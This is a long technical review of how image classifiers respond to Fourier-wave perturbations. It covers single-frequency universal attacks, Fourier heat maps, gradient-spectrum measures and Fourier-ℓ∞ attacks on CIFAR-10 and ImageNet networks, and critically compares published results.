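Tsuzuku and Sato thought, from looking at examples, that the stripes would not change a person's answer. They did not test this with an experiment on people.

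### Are the comparisons fair?

To test whether waves are special, Tsuzuku and Sato also changed one pixel at a time by the full range from black to white, at the same position in every image. The fool ratio was almost 0% at every position. Whether this comparison is fair depends on the ℓ2 lengths of the two perturbations. A wave with amplitude ε on an N×N colour image has length ε·√(3N²/2) for most frequencies, while a full change of one pixel in three channels has length at most √3, or about 1.7.

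| Images | Wave | Single pixel |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, 10/255 | 1.5 | at most 1.7 |
| SVHN, 30/255 | 4.6 | at most 1.7 |
| ImageNet, 20/255 | 21.5 | at most 1.7 |

On CIFAR, the wave and the single-pixel change are about equal in length, and the wave is far more damaging. On ImageNet, the wave is 12 times longer, as long as a change of about 154 pixels from black to white at once, so we can learn almost nothing from the single pixel's failure there.

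Random noise is the better control for large images. On ImageNet, noise drawn uniformly from −20/255 to 20/255 has length 17.6, while a wave at 10/255 has length 10.8. The wave still changed at least twice as many predictions as the noise in every network, so the shape of the pattern matters as well as its size.

Tsuzuku and Sato repeated the frequency search on a multilayer perceptron, a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units and ReLU activations. On most data sets, they found no frequencies to which it was as sensitive as the convolutional networks were. This agrees with the prediction about single frequencies and is the paper's only evidence on how convolutional and fully connected networks differ.

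This evidence is thin, however. The paper shows the perceptron's sensitivity in pictures, without a table of fool ratios. It also gives no accuracies on clean images, so we can't tell whether the perceptron resisted the waves or simply classified photographs badly but consistently. The perceptron is also much shallower than most of the convolutional networks. The experiment did not test an attack that spreads over all frequencies, against which theory predicts that the perceptron should do worse.

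### Replications and rival universal attacks

Independent groups soon found the same fragility on CIFAR. Kanai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with ordinary weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and tried all 1,024 patterns at 10/255. The worst pattern cut accuracy from 94.7% to 11.4% on CIFAR-10, about chance level, and from 67.1% to 5.2% on CIFAR-100. The attack was again less effective on MNIST, where a small network kept 86.8% accuracy against the worst wave at 80/255, a much larger perturbation than Tsuzuku and Sato had used.

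Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, averaged error rates over four trained copies of a WideResNet. Their waves had an L2 norm of 1 in each colour channel, or an amplitude of about 11/255. The worst wave raised the error rate from 5.7% to 83% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.5% to 92% on CIFAR-100. The average wave raised it to only 24% and 55%, so an attacker has to search for a more damaging frequency.

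The damage a single wave does depends on the data as well as the network. In Kanai and colleagues' tests, the worst wave at 10/255 left ResNet-18 with 60.4% accuracy on SVHN but only 11.4% on CIFAR-10, although the images are the same size. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) shows a similar gap for waves of length 3. Averaged over all frequencies, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 40.8% on CIFAR-10 but only from 96.4% to 81.9% on SVHN. Convolution alone cannot explain this difference, because it is the same on both datasets.

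None of these replications repeats the ImageNet experiment. The closest evidence on ImageNet comes from patterns that resemble waves. In *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019) scattered short wave packets with the same frequency and orientation at random positions, producing wavy stripes across the whole image. They drew 1,000 patterns at random, limited the change in each pixel to 12/256, and added each pattern to 5,000 images. The median pattern changed 34.9% of predictions for Inception v3, compared with 13.2% for random noise. The corresponding figures were 46.8% and 25.8% for ResNet-50, and 55.5% and 21.0% for VGG-19.

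The effect of the patterns varied widely across images. For VGG-19, a quarter of the images changed class under at least 90% of the patterns, and another quarter under fewer than 19%. A fool ratio near one half can therefore mean that some images change class under almost every pattern and others under few.

Co and colleagues describe a method by Khrulkov and Oseledets (2018) that follows the same reasoning as the single Fourier attack but doesn't assume a linear network. It uses the actual rate of change at a hidden layer of a trained network to compute the pattern that the layer amplifies most. The patterns for early layers look much like wavy stripes. This supports the linear analysis for the first few layers, before many activation functions have mixed the frequencies.

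Attackers who wanted the highest fool ratio moved to richer patterns than single waves. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, used computer-graphics textures with a few adjustable parameters, and reported single patterns that fooled a model on up to 90% of the images. *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020) also needs only predicted labels, but it compares its universal attack with optimised patterns and the singular-vector method, not with single waves.

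The optimised patterns have since improved. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) lists fool ratios on GoogLeNet of 55.0% for the original method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and 86.1% for a later gradient-based method, each optimised on that network. A single wave is probably further behind the best universal attacks now than in 2018, but the 2025 comparison does not include a single-wave attack.

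Single waves have stayed in use longer as a measurement tool. *F-Drop&Match* (2021) applied the single Fourier attack at 10/255 to discriminators, the networks that learn to tell an image generator's pictures from real ones. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) still uses single-frequency noise to compare versions of ResNet-18 with most of their weights removed on CIFAR-10. It leaves a systematic Fourier analysis on larger images to future work.

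### Why a high fool ratio does not confirm the training theory

Tsuzuku and Sato's propositions hold for any weights, so even a linear convolutional layer with random filters amplifies some wave at least as much as any other pattern of the same length. According to the theory of implicit bias, gradient descent also produces an end-to-end predictor w with few active frequencies. If a single wave fools a network on most images, the cause might be the convolutional structure, gradient descent, or the data.

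The propositions also concern the hidden features, while the training theory concerns the class score. Even in a linear network, the pattern that changes the features most can differ from the one that changes the score most. Suppose the filter (1, 1, 1) acts on eight pixels and the final layer reads only one position of the result. A constant row of length 1, which is a Fourier wave, changes the features by a total length of 3, the most possible, but changes the score by only 1.06. A bump of the same length on the three pixels that feed the chosen position is not a wave, and it changes the score by 1.73, the most possible.

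Many real networks, including ResNet, WideResNet, DenseNet and GoogLeNet, average each channel over all positions just before the final layer, and the average of any wave is zero. If such a network were linear and had wrap-around edges, only the few waves that downsampling turns into a constant could change its scores. The real networks' fragility to stripes must therefore depend on something the propositions leave out. ReLU is the obvious candidate, since it turned a wave with average zero into a row with average 0.25.

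Kanai and colleagues' defences fit this account. Their own method, *Absum*, penalises the absolute value of the sum of each filter's weights, which is the size of the filter's multiplier for a constant input. They reasoned that inputs are never negative after a ReLU, so this sum measures sensitivity more realistically than the worst case over all inputs. Absum raised accuracy under the worst wave on CIFAR-10 from 11.4% to 53.9%, and limiting the largest multiplier at any frequency raised it to 74.0%. Both methods lowered clean accuracy by at least five percentage points, and without adversarial training, Absum did not help against PGD. Amplification inside the layers therefore contributes to the fragility to waves but does not explain adversarial examples in general.

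The number of waves that affect the network is harder to reconcile with the training theory. Tsuzuku and Sato found a network sensitive to hundreds of orthogonal waves, whereas a linear predictor with few active frequencies would be sensitive only to those few. Averaged over all 1,024 patterns, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.7% to 69.1%, so on average at least a quarter of the patterns changed an image's classification from right to wrong. This is hard to explain even though a nonlinear network can rely on different frequencies for different images. Either the network relies on many frequencies for each image, or waves of this size move the image beyond the region where the gradient at the original image describes the network.

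## Which frequencies is a trained classifier most sensitive to?

Testing a theory about active frequencies requires measuring the network's response to every frequency, whereas an attacker needs only the worst wave. Researchers either add each wave in turn and count the network's errors, or take the Fourier transform of its input gradient. With both methods, ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers are usually fragile at middle and high frequencies, and ImageNet classifiers at low and middle ones. Most exceptions come from differences in what each paper measured.

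### The Fourier heat map

Yin and colleagues draw a heat map in four steps:

1. Choose a frequency (i, j) and build the wave U of length 1 at that frequency.
2. Multiply U by a fixed size v, and by +1 or −1 at random, separately for each colour channel.
3. Add the result to the test images and record the network's error rate.
4. Enter the error rate in cell (i, j), then move to the next frequency.

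Changing the sign moves the stripes by half a wavelength. The stripes are grey in the quarter of cases where all three channels have the same sign, and coloured in the rest. The single Fourier attack uses only grey stripes.

On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues set v to 4 and averaged over 1,000 test images. On ImageNet, they set v to 15.7 and used the whole validation set. At most frequencies, these lengths per channel give amplitudes of about 45/255 and 25/255. The CIFAR-10 waves were therefore 4.5 times as strong as Tsuzuku and Sato's, while the ImageNet waves were a quarter stronger than Tsuzuku and Sato's larger ones.

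A second kind of heat map looks inside the network. For each layer h, it records the average distance between the layer's output z on the clean image and on the perturbed one:

Z_h[i, j] = average over images of ‖z_h(x) − z_h(x + wave)‖₂

Yin and colleagues mapped which waves disturb the network after the first convolution, after each of three residual blocks and at the final class scores. Comparing the brightness of these maps between layers is risky. In a ReLU network, we can multiply one layer's output by ten and divide the next layer's weights by ten, which makes that layer's map ten times brighter without changing any prediction.

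### What noise and adversarial training change

A WideResNet with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 made many errors when images were perturbed by waves of any but the lowest frequencies. Yin and colleagues then trained two more networks, one on images with added Gaussian noise and one adversarially. Both resisted high-frequency waves far better but were more sensitive than the ordinary network to the very lowest frequencies. Tests with random noise confined to the lowest frequencies showed the same weakness, with the ordinary network making less than half as many errors as either of the other two.

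For ImageNet, they tested ResNet-50s trained with and without Gaussian noise and found the same trade-off. Their main map covers only the central 63×63 frequencies, up to 31 of a possible 112 cycles per image along each axis. Within that range, some waves cut accuracy from 76% to below 30%. At v = 24, some cut it to below 10%, although the objects remained recognisable.

The trade-off also appears with more realistic image corruptions. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10, averaged over five strengths of each corruption. Noise has much more high-frequency content than natural images, while fog and contrast changes act mostly at low frequencies. AutoAugment is a learned mixture of image transformations, and Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations.

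| Training | Clean | Shot noise | Gaussian blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 90.0 | 82.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 93.7 | 92.3 | 79.1 | 71.9 | 57.0 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 82.8 | 82.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| AutoAugment | 96.9 | 78.3 | 88.4 | 94.6 | 95.3 |

Training with Gaussian noise clearly hurt accuracy on fog and contrast, which fell by 18 and 25 points, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than three. The evidence on adversarial training is more mixed. The adversarially trained network lost nine points on clean images and only five on contrast, so its contrast result could reflect a worse classifier overall.

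Later work strengthens the case against adversarial training. In *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, Chan, Ong and Tan (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD. Accuracy fell by 14 points on clean images, 30 on fog and 34 on contrast. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo report a similar loss on 25 ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell only from 84.6% to 81.8% on clean images, but from 44.6% to 13.7% on fog.

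Making a network more robust to low-frequency waves does not guarantee that it will perform better on a low-frequency corruption such as fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, because real fog has spatial structure that is missing from its average spectrum.

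### Measuring sensitivity with gradients

Krishnamachari and colleagues avoid choosing a wave size by using the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The Fourier transform of this gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each Fourier coefficient. They average the gradient over the three colour channels, transform it, and square the modulus of each coefficient to get its power. They then add up the power in rings around the zero frequency:

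P_k = (power in ring k) / (total power, without the zero frequency)

Ring k contains every frequency whose distance from zero rounds to the whole number k. The final measure is the average of P_k over 1,000 validation images.

For ordinary ImageNet networks, the power spread over a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks had most power at high frequencies, and networks trained on SVHN's house numbers had most at low frequencies. Adversarial training moved the power to low frequencies on all the data sets tested.

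Krishnamachari and colleagues also drew heat maps of errors under waves of length 4, and these broadly agreed with the gradients. The CIFAR-10 network made most errors at middle to high frequencies and the SVHN network at low to middle ones. The researchers then trained networks with a penalty on gradient power outside a chosen frequency range. Networks penalised for power outside the low frequencies became most error-prone under low-frequency waves, and those trained to favour middle frequencies became most error-prone under middle-frequency waves. Because the researchers changed the gradients directly and the heat maps changed accordingly, this is better evidence of a link between the two than a correlation measured on ordinary networks.

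### When gradients and heat maps disagree

In a nonlinear network, the gradient can change before a wave reaches full strength. For example, suppose a max-pooling block contains the values 0.50 and 0.49, and a fine stripe subtracts 0.1 from the first and adds 0.1 to the second. Only the first value has a nonzero gradient, so a linear estimate is that the maximum will fall by 0.1. But the new values are 0.40 and 0.59, so the maximum rises by 0.09.

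Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, found that max-pooling adds high-frequency power to the gradients of a ResNet-50, even before training. When they removed the high frequencies, the remaining gradient predicted the network's output after a finite step nearly as accurately as the full gradient did. A gradient measure can therefore exaggerate how much fine stripes matter at realistic perturbation sizes.

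Large waves cause a different problem for heat maps. At length 4, the average wave cut the accuracy of Krishnamachari and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 94.9% to 31.5%. Random guessing would give 10%, so many cells in such a map must be close to the highest possible error, which makes those frequencies hard to rank. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues' waves of length 40 caused at least 95% error over a large area around the lowest frequencies. Smaller waves separate the frequencies better but may miss weaker sensitivities.

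Clipping pixel values at white can also add a low-frequency change to the test image. A wave on a white background loses its bright halves and keeps its dark ones, so an amplitude of 45 grey levels darkens the background by about 14 levels on average. The network's errors may then come from this darkening or from the intended stripes.

The gradient measure also misses some colour effects. If the loss rises with red stripes and falls equally with blue ones, averaging the channels before the transform cancels the two gradients, and the measured sensitivity at that frequency is zero. In a heat map, by contrast, the random signs produce stripes with opposite signs in red and blue on half the images.

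Finally, the rings contain different numbers of frequencies. In a 32×32 image, ring 1 has eight and ring 15 has about 94, so a network equally sensitive to every wave would have about 12 times as much power in ring 15. Even if each wave in ring 15 had only a third of the effect of each wave in ring 1, ring 15 would have more total power, because power scales with the square of the effect and 94/9 is greater than 8. So a high share of power in the outer rings does not mean that a typical fine wave does more damage than a typical broad one.

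### Why published claims differ

*Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues, 2022) averaged the gradient over the frequencies in each ring instead of summing its power. It found that the sensitivity of VGG networks on CIFAR-10 generally decreased with frequency, whereas Krishnamachari and colleagues reported the opposite for a ResNet-50 on the same data. Summing favors rings that contain more frequencies, which can explain some of this difference, but the architectures also differed.

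The claims in the literature rest on rather different measurements:

| Work | Data | What it measures | Most sensitive frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsuzuku and Sato | ImageNet | Fool ratio, amplitude 20/255 | Low and middle |
| Yin and colleagues | ImageNet, up to 31 cycles | Error, amplitude 25/255 | All but the lowest |
| Krishnamachari and colleagues | ImageNet | Gradient power per ring | Middle |
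| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Error, amplitude 45/255 | All but the lowest |
| Krishnamachari and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Gradient power per ring | High |
| Godfrey and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Average gradient per ring | Low |
| Chan and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN | Gradient spectrum beside the images' own | High |

The ImageNet results can be reconciled because the maps cover different frequency ranges. Tsuzuku and Sato mapped frequencies up to 112 cycles per image and found networks sensitive to low and middle frequencies but relatively robust to high ones. The main map of Yin and colleagues stopped at 31 cycles per image, so the band they found sensitive, all but the lowest frequencies on their map, could be the same one.

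Resolution explains part of the contrast with CIFAR-10. The highest frequency a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image can contain is 16 cycles along each axis, which falls in the lowest seventh of the ImageNet range. A network sensitive to patterns with 8 to 16 cycles across the image would therefore count as sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10 but to low frequencies on ImageNet. Training one architecture on the same photographs at several sizes would show how much of the contrast comes from resolution.

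The choice between an ℓ2 and an ℓ∞ limit has little effect on the shape of a heat map, because waves of equal amplitude have the same ℓ2 norm at nearly all frequencies. These heat maps all compare waves of equal size, but the amplitude of natural images falls off as 1/f, so a wave of 16 cycles is 16 times larger relative to the image's own content at that frequency than a wave of one cycle. Scaling each wave in proportion to that content would make the classifier look far more sensitive to low frequencies, and would change the map much more than the choice of norm does.

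The choice of baseline also matters for SVHN. Chan and colleagues describe networks trained on it as relying heavily on high frequencies, while Krishnamachari and colleagues call them sensitive to low ones. Chan and colleagues compared the gradient's spectrum with that of the images, which is concentrated at low frequencies. A gradient can have a larger share of its power at high frequencies than the images do, even if most of its power is at low frequencies.

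The data also change the networks themselves. Godfrey and colleagues explain this with a linear network trained with weight decay. In the one-layer case with squared error, and with the frequencies uncorrelated, weight decay multiplies the ordinary least-squares coefficient at each frequency by

τ / (τ + λ)

where τ is the variance of the training images at that frequency and λ is the strength of the weight decay. With λ = 1, a frequency with variance 4 keeps 80% of its coefficient, and one with variance 0.25 keeps 20%. Since depth strengthens the preference for few frequencies, the authors expected it to increase the effect.

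They tested this by removing the low frequencies from CIFAR-10 before training. The sensitivity of VGG networks then dipped near the cutoff and rose again at higher frequencies, as the account predicts. It also rose at the very lowest frequencies, which these training images did not contain, and the linear theory does not explain this. In full-width convolutional networks with ReLU, greater depth and stronger weight decay both brought the sensitivity closer to the spectrum of the training images.

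One remaining conflict is that Godfrey and colleagues' VGG networks had their steepest gradients at low frequencies, where Yin and colleagues found a CIFAR-10 network most robust. Ring size cannot explain this, because both methods treat each wave separately. The size of the wave might, since a gradient that is steep at the original image may not stay steep over 45 grey levels. Architecture might also explain it, because Godfrey and colleagues report that their predictions can fail in networks with residual connections, which Yin and colleagues' WideResNet has.

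### What the map leaves out

A heat map fairly compares a classifier's sensitivity to single waves of one chosen size, but it gives no upper limit on the damage from combined waves. Suppose a linear predictor gives an image a score of 1, and each of 1,024 waves can change that score by 0.01. No single wave causes an error, so the image adds nothing to any cell of the map. Adding all the waves at that size, each with the sign that lowers the score, reduces it by 10.24, which is enough to cause an error.

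Even for one wave, the random sign makes the test weaker than an attack. In a two-class linear network on greyscale images, one of the two signs always moves the score away from the decision boundary. A wave that could fool the network on every image with the right sign would therefore produce an error rate of only about 50%.

Averaging over images also hides whether the network relies on only a few frequencies for each image, which matters for the theory of implicit bias. If each image were vulnerable to ten waves out of 1,000, with a different ten for each image, every cell of the heat map would show about 1% error and the map would look flat. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that the share of gradient power in each ring was consistent between images, but a ring can contain dozens of waves, so different images could still depend on different waves within it. A broad heat map is therefore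 weak evidence against a network using few frequencies per image. Like a high fool ratio, a map from one trained network also cannot identify the cause of the sensitivity.

### Heat maps since 2025

Recent work mostly uses heat maps to compare training methods. *FastDINOv2* (2025) applied them to DINOv2, an image model that learns without labels, after training it on coarse image content first. Errors fell most around low frequencies but rose in part of the middle-to-high range, a trade-off that a single average would have hidden. In *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, the pruning method with the smallest average loss across its CIFAR-10 map also improved robustness to corrupted images from 100 ImageNet classes.

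*Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (2025) measured the contrast sensitivity of larger models, a test which is borrowed from the study of human vision and depends on the faintest pattern a model can detect. Many of the models were less sensitive at low frequencies, possibly because training had made them ignore gradual changes in lighting. This resembles the robustness that Yin and colleagues found at the lowest frequencies, although detecting a pattern is a different task from classifying an object when a pattern has been added to the image.

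*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to models that process both text and images. It adds noise to one frequency band at a time, or removes that band, while keeping the average pixel distortion constant. A heat map also compares distortions of equal size, but this method tests whole bands, so it cannot show whether a single wave would be enough.

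## Do deep convolutional networks resist attacks bounded in the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm?

A heat map shows the effect of one wave at a time, while a Fourier-ℓ∞ attack may change every frequency at once, each by at most ε. Linear theory predicts that convolutional networks resist this attack better than fully connected ones. Faghri and colleagues built the attack and ran it on about 25 convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, most trained to be robust. Every network lost almost all its accuracy at ε = 20/255. But the test included no fully connected networks, so the results don't show whether the prediction is right.

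### How the attack chooses its perturbation

Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. A small perturbation δ raises the loss by about ⟨g, δ⟩, so the duality argument for linear predictors applies with g in place of w. It gives the best step as

F(δ)[k] = ε · F(g)[k] / |F(g)[k]|

The attacker takes the Fourier transform of the gradient, sets the modulus of each coefficient to ε while keeping its angle, and transforms the result back into pixels. The resulting pixel values are real apart from rounding errors, which Faghri and colleagues discard. Dividing a real number by its modulus leaves only its sign, so rescaling the coefficients this way extends the sign step of PGD to complex numbers.

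Suppose the gradient on four pixels is (3, 1, 1, 1). Its spectrum is also (3, 1, 1, 1), so all four phases are zero. The sign step of PGD changes every pixel by ε. The Fourier step sets all four coefficients to ε, which changes the first pixel by 2ε and leaves the others unchanged. Both steps raise the loss by 6ε.

A full Fourier step always has a flat spectrum, so the gradient affects only the angles, which determine where in the image the waves reinforce each other. In the attacked CIFAR-10 images the paper shows, pixel-ℓ∞ perturbations look like random noise, while Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations cluster around fine details of the object.

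One step is enough for a linear predictor, but a deep network's gradient changes as the image moves, so the attacker takes several. The algorithm printed in the paper adds a full step of size ε each time and never checks the total. After 20 steps in the same direction, a coefficient would have moved by 20ε. The paper's appendix supplies the missing operation, a projection that brings the accumulated perturbation back inside the limit:

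F(δ)[k] ← F(δ)[k] · min(1, ε/|F(δ)[k]|)

Each coefficient is a point in the complex plane. If it lies outside the disc of radius ε, the projection moves it straight towards zero until it reaches the edge, which is the nearest allowed point. Limiting the real and imaginary parts to ε separately would be a mistake, because it would allow a modulus of up to 1.41ε.

Pixel values must also stay between black and white, and the paper does not discuss how enforcing this can break the Fourier-ℓ∞ bound. Clipping pixels never increases a perturbation's pixel-ℓ∞ norm, but it can increase the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm. For example, the perturbation ε·(1, 1, 1, −1) has modulus ε at all four frequencies. If the fourth pixel is already black, clipping changes the perturbation to ε·(1, 1, 1, 0), whose constant Fourier coefficient is 1.5ε. An attack that clips last can therefore exceed its Fourier limit, so an implementation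 has to satisfy both constraints together.

The attacker can also give each frequency its own limit, as long as conjugate partners have the same limit. Setting the limit to zero outside a chosen band produces a low-frequency or high-frequency attack. Limits that vary smoothly with frequency can imitate natural corruptions such as blur.

### What the same ε allows in each norm

Setting ε = 8/255 allows very different changes in the two norms, as the earlier example of a single wave and a single pixel showed. The table gives the largest possible changes to one 32×32 colour channel, in grey levels, with the unitary transform.

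| Change | Pixel ℓ∞ ≤ 8/255 | Fourier-ℓ∞ ≤ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 8 | 255 |
| Amplitude of one wave | 8 | 0.5 |
| Uniform brightness | 8 | 0.25 |
| ℓ2 length of the whole perturbation | 256 | 256 |

Each pixel's value is 1/32 of the sum of the channel's 1,024 Fourier terms. If every wave has size ε and they all crest at the same pixel, that pixel changes by 1,024ε/32 = 32ε. At ε = 8/255 this is about 1.0, the full range from black to white. Whether ε bounds the pixel ℓ∞ norm or the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm, the largest ℓ2 length per channel is 32ε, because the perturbation has 1,024 entries of size at most ε.

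A perturbation that uses the whole Fourier budget therefore has a root-mean-square change of ε per pixel, whatever the angles are. Random angles spread the change over the channel like faint noise, while aligned angles concentrate it all in one pixel, where it is easy to see.

Neither set of perturbations contains the other unless we multiply one of the limits by at least 32, so equal ε does not mean that the attacks are equally visible or equally hard to resist. Resisting every perturbation within a Fourier limit of 8/255 in all three channels is also very demanding in one respect, because the network must withstand a change of any single pixel to any colour.

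### The test on RobustBench models

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that compares defended image classifiers under standard attacks. Faghri and colleagues took 25 CIFAR-10 models from it:

- one with ordinary training;
- ten with adversarial training against pixel-ℓ∞ attacks;
- eight with adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks;
- six with training against image corruptions such as noise and blur.

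They put the Fourier step into AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, and ran two of its PGD variants, which adjust the step size automatically and maximise different losses. Each attack ran for 20 iterations without restarts. They increased ε from 0 to 8/255 in steps of 0.5/255 and recorded the largest ε at which accuracy fell by at most one percentage point.

By this measure, the models trained against corruptions were about as robust as the adversarially trained ones. The paper shows the values only in a plot. It describes the corruption models as having no adversarial training, but two of the six used a form of it based on a perceptual distance between images.

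The similarity may arise because adversarial training within a pixel-ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 never changes a pixel by more than 8 grey levels, while a Fourier-ℓ∞ attack with an ε of about 3/255 can change one pixel by 100. A network can therefore be robust to the perturbations it trained on and still fail against concentrated ones.

The one-point threshold also hides much of what adversarial training achieves. With 10,000 test images, the score depends only on the 100 correctly classified images that are easiest to attack. Two networks that each lose one point of accuracy at 2/255 would receive the same score even if, at 8/255, one lost ten points and the other ninety. Still, the measure is close to the theory's own definition of robustness, which depends only on the image that is easiest to attack. Faghri and colleagues also argue that, for security, even one wrong prediction is a vulnerability.

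At ε = 20/255, every model had almost zero accuracy. The paper calls these perturbations perceptually small, which is doubtful. A full-strength attack at this size changes pixels by a root-mean-square of 20 grey levels and has an ℓ2 length of 2.5 per channel. Soklaski and colleagues judged single waves with an ℓ2 length of 4 to be about as visually disruptive as the most severe corruptions in the standard CIFAR benchmark. The Fourier perturbation is more than half that length, although its different shape may make it more or less visible.

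The length over all three channels is about 4.3, nearly nine times the limit of 0.5 that RobustBench uses for its ℓ2 ranking on CIFAR-10. An attack that large should defeat these models in almost any norm. Reporting accuracy under pixel-ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks of the same length would have shown whether the Fourier limit makes any difference.

A stronger attack may also have been possible. This one ran for twenty iterations from one starting point, half as many iterations as Faghri and colleagues used in another CIFAR-10 experiment with pixel attacks. More iterations and restarts could only lower the measured tolerances. The failure at 20/255 would still stand, because a stronger attack would not restore any accuracy.

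### Low and high frequencies

Faghri and colleagues also compared attacks confined to low and high frequencies. Against a network with ordinary training, the high-frequency attack worked at 8/255, but the low-frequency attack needed 50/255. They concluded that high-frequency attacks succeed more easily. This fits the heat map of Yin and colleagues, in which an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was most robust at the lowest frequencies.

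The evidence is a set of example images at chosen values of ε, with no curve of accuracy against ε for each band. Other examples in the paper use 15/255 for high frequencies and 45/255 for low ones, a ratio of three, compared with about six elsewhere. The paper also does not give the cutoff between the bands.

The cutoff matters because there are far fewer low frequencies than high ones. To first order, an attack on a band raises the loss by ε times the sum of the gradient's moduli in that band. Suppose the low band contains the 25 frequencies with at most two cycles along each axis, and the high band contains the other 999. The two attacks then have almost the same ℓ2 length:

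- low frequencies at 50/255: √25 × 50 = 250 grey levels;
- high frequencies at 8/255: √999 × 8 ≈ 253 grey levels.

The two attacks would raise the loss equally if the average modulus of the gradient were 6.4 times larger in the low band, because 25 × 50 × 6.4 is about 999 × 8. With this cutoff, a network could be six times more sensitive to a typical low-frequency wave than to a typical high-frequency one and still need the larger ε in the low band. The comparison therefore shows that the high band as a whole can do more damage for a given limit per frequency, but not that each high-frequency wave does more.

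The result also may not extend to other networks. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari and colleagues found that the spectrum of an ordinary adversarial perturbation closely follows the sensitivity of the network under attack. For example, perturbations against networks regularised to rely on middle frequencies had most of their power at those frequencies. Since adversarial training shifts a network's sensitivity towards low frequencies, it should narrow the gap between the two bands and might reverse it. The paper's pictures include adversarially trained networks, but it reports no success rates for the two bands on them.

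### What the result means for the theory

Faghri and colleagues set out to find the attacks that existing models resist best, whereas most researchers design attacks to fool those models. They derived the Fourier-ℓ∞ attack from their corollary that a two-layer linear convolutional network is maximally robust to it. They then reported that it was "a strong attack against current robust models", which seems contradictory.

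A collapse at 20/255 does not contradict the theory, because even a maximally robust network would collapse there if no classifier could withstand an attack of that size. Withstanding 20/255 would not confirm the theory either, since a fully connected network might withstand 40/255.

The test lacks the comparisons that could settle the matter:

- All 25 models are convolutional, so there is nothing to compare them with.
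- Their accuracies on clean images differ, and the paper does not adjust for this.
- The paper does not estimate the largest tolerance that the CIFAR-10 images allow, so we cannot tell whether any model came close to it.
- There is no Fourier-ℓ1 attack.

The choice of models is another problem. The theory describes the solution that gradient descent selects when nothing else favours robustness, but only one of the 25 models had ordinary training. The others were trained with attacks, corruptions or extra transformations, any of which could change which frequencies a network uses. Even if these models had been extremely robust, their training, rather than convolution, might have been the reason.

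Another CIFAR-10 experiment in the same paper shows that results for linear models may not carry over to deep ones. Penalising the right norm of a linear model's weights leads to maximal robustness as the penalty becomes very small. Faghri and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a WideResNet trained with TRADES, which penalises changes in the network's output under attack, but reducing this penalty made the network less robust. They suggested that a larger network and longer training might restore the linear pattern, but did not test this. The experiment used pixel-ℓ∞ attacks and a different kind of penalty, so it is only indirect evidence about Fourier robustness.

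The paper acknowledges most of these limits. It offers no new defence for nonlinear models, and it states that extending the theory to them requires further assumptions and that the theory gives no guarantee beyond the maximally robust ε. In his thesis, Faghri added that nonlinear models might need quite different mathematics, which could take years to find. He also denied that the right architecture, optimiser or regulariser would be enough for every model or task.

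He is more hopeful in his closing chapter, where he suggests that a suitable architecture, "e.g., convolution versus fully-connected", would greatly reduce the need for adversarial training and sometimes remove it. The linear results make this idea reasonable to investigate, but the CIFAR-10 test does not support it.

### Later evaluations

No published study appears to have repeated the Fourier-ℓ∞ evaluation on newer classifiers, including those of 2025 and 2026. Later work on the frequency content of attacks has mostly limited perturbations in other ways. *Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias* (2023) studies a closely related question, but with pixel-ℓ∞ attacks. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) covers newer architectures, including ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, but it measures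 the spectra of perturbations under pixel-ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits and does not limit the spectra directly.

Some recent attacks act directly on Fourier coefficients but do not test the corollary. A Fourier-ℓ∞ limit allows the same change at every frequency, whereas the changes in these attacks depend on how much of each frequency the image already contains. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses attacks that multiply each coefficient's modulus or shift its phase, and *PhaseAT* (2026) trains networks for medical images against phase shifts of limited size. Raising every modulus by up to 10% allows a coefficient of 10 to change by 1, but a coefficient of 0.1 by only 0.01. Turning a coefficient's phase by an angle φ moves it by 2 sin(φ/2) times its modulus, which also allows larger changes at the strong low frequencies of natural images.

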